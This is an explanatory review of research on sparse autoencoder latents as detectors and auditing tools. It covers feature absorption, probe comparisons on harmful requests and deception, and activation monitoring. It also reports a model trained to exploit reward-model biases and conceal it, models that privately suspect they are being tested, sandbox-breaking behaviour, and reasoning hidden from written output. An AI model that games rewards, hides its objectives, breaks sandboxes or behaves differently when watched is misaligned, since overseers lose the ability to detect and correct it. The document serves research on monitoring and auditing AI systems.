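The idea that absorption could hide rare behaviour from an auditor is still an inference. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared SAE latents with ordinary probes as detectors of harmful requests, restricted content, deception and many other concepts, but none of them measured absorption. The latents were mostly no better than the probes, and often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of cases. Absorption would cause these results, but so would several other problems.

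In audits, by contrast, investigators mostly use SAE latents to form hypotheses about what a model might be doing, then check those hypotheses by other methods.

### What absorption predicts for a probe on many latents

A probe on 20 or 1,000 latents can pick up absorbing latents along with the main one, but only if some of its training examples activate them.

Suppose an SAE has a "deception" latent and two narrower latents, one for forged documents and one for invented test results, and that both narrow latents have absorbed the deception direction. An auditor trains several detectors on ordinary lies and forged documents, then tries them on invented test results:

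| Detector | Forged documents (in the training set) | Invented test results (new) |
|---|---|---|
| "Deception" latent alone | misses | misses |
| Probe on many latents | catches | misses |
| Probe on the SAE's reconstruction | catches | catches |
| Ordinary probe on the activation | catches | catches |

The ordinary probe has learned the deception direction, which is present in every case. The absorbing latent adds that direction to the reconstruction too. But the "invented test results" latent never fired while the probe on many latents was being trained, so training would not have given that latent any weight.

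This example assumes full absorption and an ordinary probe that learns the shared direction instead of a separate cue for each kind of deception. Still, it gives a way to tell absorption from a simpler failure, in which the SAE loses the information altogether and a probe on the reconstruction would fail as well.

### Harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful requests from users, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

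The training set had about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added (text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse). It also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 3,850 prompts in the shifted test set came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and kinds of harmless prompts that look harmful.

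Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the shifted set.

A single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. Training the SAE further on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap. About 20 latents together fitted the training examples and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the shifted set.

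Absorption predicts both of those results. However, a probe on the reconstruction of the original Gemma Scope SAE scored only 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below it on the shifted set. Absorption should leave the reconstruction intact, so this part of the loss probably has another cause, such as relevant features that have no latent. (The reconstruction probe had its own training run, so it may also have settled on a direction that transfers less well.)

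The DeepMind team lists absorption among the known flaws of SAEs but doesn't test whether it caused these failures. Another possible explanation it gives is that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. If so, even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. The team also suggests that the SAE may be missing some directions, or may represent misleading patterns in the data just as well as the real signal.

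Another experiment tested whether the SAEs had seen too few harmful prompts. Adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's chat data made no significant difference, even when the team repeated them several times or reset some of the latents first. The runs showed no sign of a large benefit, though they were noisy enough to hide a small one.

### A wider range of concepts

Detecting harmful intent might be a bad task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

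For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They then tested whether adding this method would help someone who already had five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. That person would choose the method that did best on validation data, and the researchers measured the chosen method's performance on separate test data.

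With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes won the selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful inputs might prevent overfitting:

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain |
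| Wrong labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average gain |
| Shifted data | eight tasks with altered test examples | ordinary probe usually better |

The first two conditions resemble an auditor's situation with a rare behaviour, where there may be only a few known cases among many normal transcripts. SAE latents didn't help on average in these conditions, but they did do better on some individual tasks, so they might happen to help an auditor with a particular concept.

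One missed detection in the shifted tests looks a lot like absorption. A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and did not fire on the French one.

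This counts as absorption only if the model represents a shared "living room" concept in both languages and another latent supplies its direction in French. Neither condition was tested. The latent might track only the English phrase, in which case it has no gap and its label is too broad. Either way, a latent that looked nearly perfect to an auditor in English would miss the French cases.

### Does absorption explain the weak results?

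The same study gives some indirect evidence that absorption hurts SAE probes. The probes did better at higher L0, where SAEs absorb less. But a denser SAE also keeps more information of every kind, which could also explain the improvement. Width had little effect on the probes, although absorption in first-letter tasks rises with width.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, using probes on 16 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The eight included Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce first-letter absorption by a factor of five to ten. If absorption were the main limit on these probes, Matryoshka SAEs should have clearly outperformed the other designs.

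That is evidence against absorption as the main bottleneck, though only for this kind of probe. A probe with 16 latents and training examples that match the test can already recover many absorbed cases, so removing absorption would improve it little. Absorption should matter more when a single latent has to detect the concept, and Chanin and colleagues did find that some weighted Matryoshka SAEs beat ordinary ones in that setting. The missing experiment would compare SAE designs by testing probes with a few latents on kinds of cases absent from their training data.

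### Monitoring GPT-4o

SAE probes did better in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, a 2025 study by Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and tested it on four tasks: harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

They took each latent's highest strength anywhere in the passage (max-pooling) and trained a probe on the roughly 1,000 latents that best separated the classes. With enough training data, this probe generally beat an ordinary probe on the last token. The exception was sentiment with little training data, where the last token seems to contain most of the signal and the other tokens mainly add noise.

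For harassment, as few as ten latents were competitive when training data was plentiful. A practical monitor can therefore use more than one latent, and one with ten inputs is still small enough for a person to inspect.

Part of the advantage may come from reading the whole passage rather than from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried max-pooling, on 60 of their tasks, and the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes use all the tokens too, through a learned weighting. Tillman and Mossing's ordinary probe read only the last token, and max-pooling the raw activations made it worse, so their comparison does not show how much the SAE itself contributed.

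Unfamiliar data caused problems here as well. Tillman and Mossing trained detectors on English passages and tested them on other languages, then trained detectors on single messages and tested them on whole conversations. They ran both tests on two categories of content. In two of the four comparisons, SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary probes that performed equally well on familiar data. The languages test was harder for SAEs, as with the "living room" latent.

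They also trained probes on the encoder's outputs before the cut-off that sets most latents to zero, but this made no substantial difference. Latents that narrowly miss the cut-off therefore don't seem to have been a major problem for this monitor. The result is weaker evidence about absorption, because an absorbed latent's encoder row cancels the signal, so its output is already low before the cut-off.

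The most data-efficient method used no SAE. It appended a question about the content, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained a probe on the model's activations just before its answer. This requires extra computation for every passage, so Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes for monitors that can't spare the computation but have plenty of training data.

### Deception

The 2026 test in *Beyond Liars' Bench* comes closest to the behaviour that auditors worry about. It trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four quite different kinds of lie. One set of probes took ordinary activations from layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B as input, and the other took the activations of the 131,072 latents in an SAE at the same layer.

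With logistic regression, the simplest of the probes, the results were:

| Kind of lie | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, SAE | Recall, ordinary | Recall, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be human, or to be an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

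The SAE version caught fewer lies in every row, but this does not show absorption, even though the test used kinds of deception that were missing from the probe's training data. Three of the four ordinary probes did no better than chance, and the fourth ranked honest answers above lies more often than not. The ordinary probes therefore gave no sign of a direction shared by these lies and the training examples that the SAE latents could have missed.

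The recall figures also depend on a fixed threshold, so they can differ even when two probes separate lies from honest answers equally well. Another simple probe showed the opposite pattern on the first kind of lie, with 19% recall on ordinary activations and 66% on SAE latents.

The activations do seem to contain the signal. Probes that read the model's reaction to a follow-up question, and had access to examples from the same test set, reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.92. They did about equally well with and without the SAE. The harder problem in this experiment was finding training examples that transfer, which also affects ordinary probes.

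### Using latents to examine another detector

SAE latents can also help explain what an ordinary probe has learned. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues decomposed the direction of a probe that detects whether a statement is true into SAE latents. They used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and instructed it to answer factual questions falsely.

They ranked the latents twice, once by the overlap between each latent's decoder column and the probe's direction, and once by the estimated effect of changing the latent on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

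Ablating 16 latents that ranked highly in both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and ablating random latents changed 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time, but it did not become more honest, because the changes mostly turned "True" into "False" regardless of which was correct.

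A third method selected latents by both their overlap with the probe and how strongly they fire. The 16 latents selected this way changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as the 16 selected by overlap alone.

An auditor who searched for absorbing latents by overlap alone would rank a latent like "short" far too low, because it overlaps weakly with the S direction but fires strongly. Tiwari and colleagues don't study absorption, but their result supports measuring what each latent contributes on the cases of interest and then ablating it.

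Here the SAE supplied latents that might matter, and ablation then showed which ones did, so the method could tolerate many wrong candidates.

### A model with a planted objective

Audits with a known answer are a better test of whether SAEs help people find something unexpected. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four human teams investigated a model that the company had deliberately given a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training, and to conceal this.

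Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as a preference for responses that recommend films or encourage people to vote. They then rewarded responses that exploited most of these biases, and finally trained the model to hide what it was doing. The model also exploited biases it had not been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors that were rewarded.

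An automated interrogator got almost no confessions from the finished model in 100 attempts, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation or complete a third-person description of the assistant also failed. In Anthropic's original experiment, those two methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

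Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. They summed each latent's activation at the start of the assistant's turn across all the prompts from the second training stage, and examined the 20 with the highest totals. One of these, latent 30277, fired when the model exploited a bias by adding a country's population in brackets, using pointless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. It also fired on the invented documents about the biases.

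This is roughly the opposite of absorption, since a single latent covered several quite different forms of the behaviour. A likely reason is that the SAE was trained on the original Llama model, before the planted objective was added. It could not have learned a separate latent for each bias, so there were no narrow latents to absorb the general one. The SAE in Anthropic's original interpretability audit was trained on the invented documents, so absorption was possible there in principle.

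The latent's label would still have misled an auditor. On ordinary conversations with the original model, latent 30277 fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning, which doesn't suggest a hidden objective. To find the connection, an auditor would have to read the text on which the latent fires in the suspect model.

The discovery is also less impressive than it would be in a blind test, because the researchers knew what they had planted and could recognise the right latent among 20. They also used prompts from the training set that had produced the behaviour. They give examples of where the latent fires but don't report its recall for each bias, and they say they don't know whether finding it would have led an auditing team to the hidden objective.

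The replication shows that an SAE can contain a useful clue when questioning fails, but not how often an auditor would notice the clue or how many clues in other latents would prove irrelevant.

### SAEs in published safety assessments

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported latents related to deception, power-seeking and bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, but this was a research demonstration. Anthropic's more recent system cards, the documents AI companies publish about a model's abilities and safety tests, describe interpretability as part of the assessment of a model before its release.

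The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a study of how the model's internal representations changed during training. Anthropic also inhibited the model's representations of being tested and measured the effect on its behaviour in staged scenarios. This matters because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with SAE latents and two other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. This is a modest claim, and it does not extend to certifying that a behaviour is absent.

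The alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in restricted form in April 2026, also used an SAE. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in that model's card, the SAE covered a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The investigators used gradients to estimate which latents causally affected the model's output.

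Choosing latents by their effect on the output gives some protection against absorption. If a narrow latent has absorbed the deception direction, and that direction affects the output, the narrow latent should rank highly even though the "deception" latent does not activate. The method still requires a transcript in which the behaviour occurs, and someone has to interpret the narrow latent correctly.

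Anthropic has since added a method that doesn't depend on a fixed set of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit of Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods.

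AI agents given the tool also investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. They outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This tests usefulness to an auditor more directly than the replication with latent 30277, because the agents had to reach the answer themselves.

Such a system has no latents, so it can't show absorption in the usual sense, but its descriptions could omit general concepts in a similar way. If "invented test results" is enough for the second model to rebuild the deception direction, training gives the first model little reason to mention deception separately. Training also doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by checking whether descriptions leave out general concepts that a probe can detect.

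Behavioural tests are becoming harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two newest Claude models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Its assessment combined interpretability research with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

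### Detection and discovery

Researchers disagree about how much the weak detection results should count against SAEs. The DeepMind team argued that a real advance in interpretability should beat simple methods on some important task, and that detecting harmful intent is such a task. It gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. In its December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team described a wider shift from complete reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems.

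Goodfire, an interpretability company with a stake in SAEs, thinks the tests may underestimate them. In a post about detecting personal information for the company Rakuten, it objects that recent evaluations mostly used clearly defined tasks, good labels and little change between training and test data, while real conditions are messier. This is a fair criticism of many benchmarks but less convincing against the studies above. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels and shifted the test data, the DeepMind team tested new jailbreaks, and SAEs gained no advantage in either study.

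The evidence for SAEs as discovery tools is stronger, and some of it comes from their critics. While preparing the harmful-intent data, the DeepMind team noticed that one of the best latents for telling the two classes apart responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this and other formatting differences before comparing the detectors, and the fixes probably improved the ordinary probe too.

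Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences in a standard test of grammar. Many of the sentences where its firing didn't match the official labels were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation revealed that AI-written text more often ended with a full stop, while human text more often ended with a space.

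But in both cases, the researchers made the same discovery with an ordinary probe when they looked at the text that activated it most. The DeepMind team also thinks it could plausibly have found its data problem without an SAE. The SAE was mainly more convenient, since its latents come with examples and draft labels that people can read quickly.

Automatic draft labels can also be wrong. One latent distinguished Italian places from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone using SAEs for discovery can correct such a label after reading more examples, but a monitor built from latents chosen by label could omit this one.

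An SAE is more than a convenience when an auditor has no labelled cases, because an ordinary probe can't be trained without them. The audit of the model with the planted objective comes closest to this situation, although its auditors knew what the objective was. Absorption does less damage in discovery than in detection, because a discovery tool that misses a case loses one possible lead, which other latents or transcripts may supply, whereas a monitor that is supposed to catch every case can't recover the ones it misses.

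In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully decomposing models into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and to monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

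Finding the cause of a known incident is similar to work that SAEs have already helped with, because investigators have a starting point and can test each lead. Low recall is a much bigger problem when monitoring for unspoken misalignment. If the written reasoning shows no sign of a problem and the relevant latent does not activate, auditors may have no reason to look more closely.
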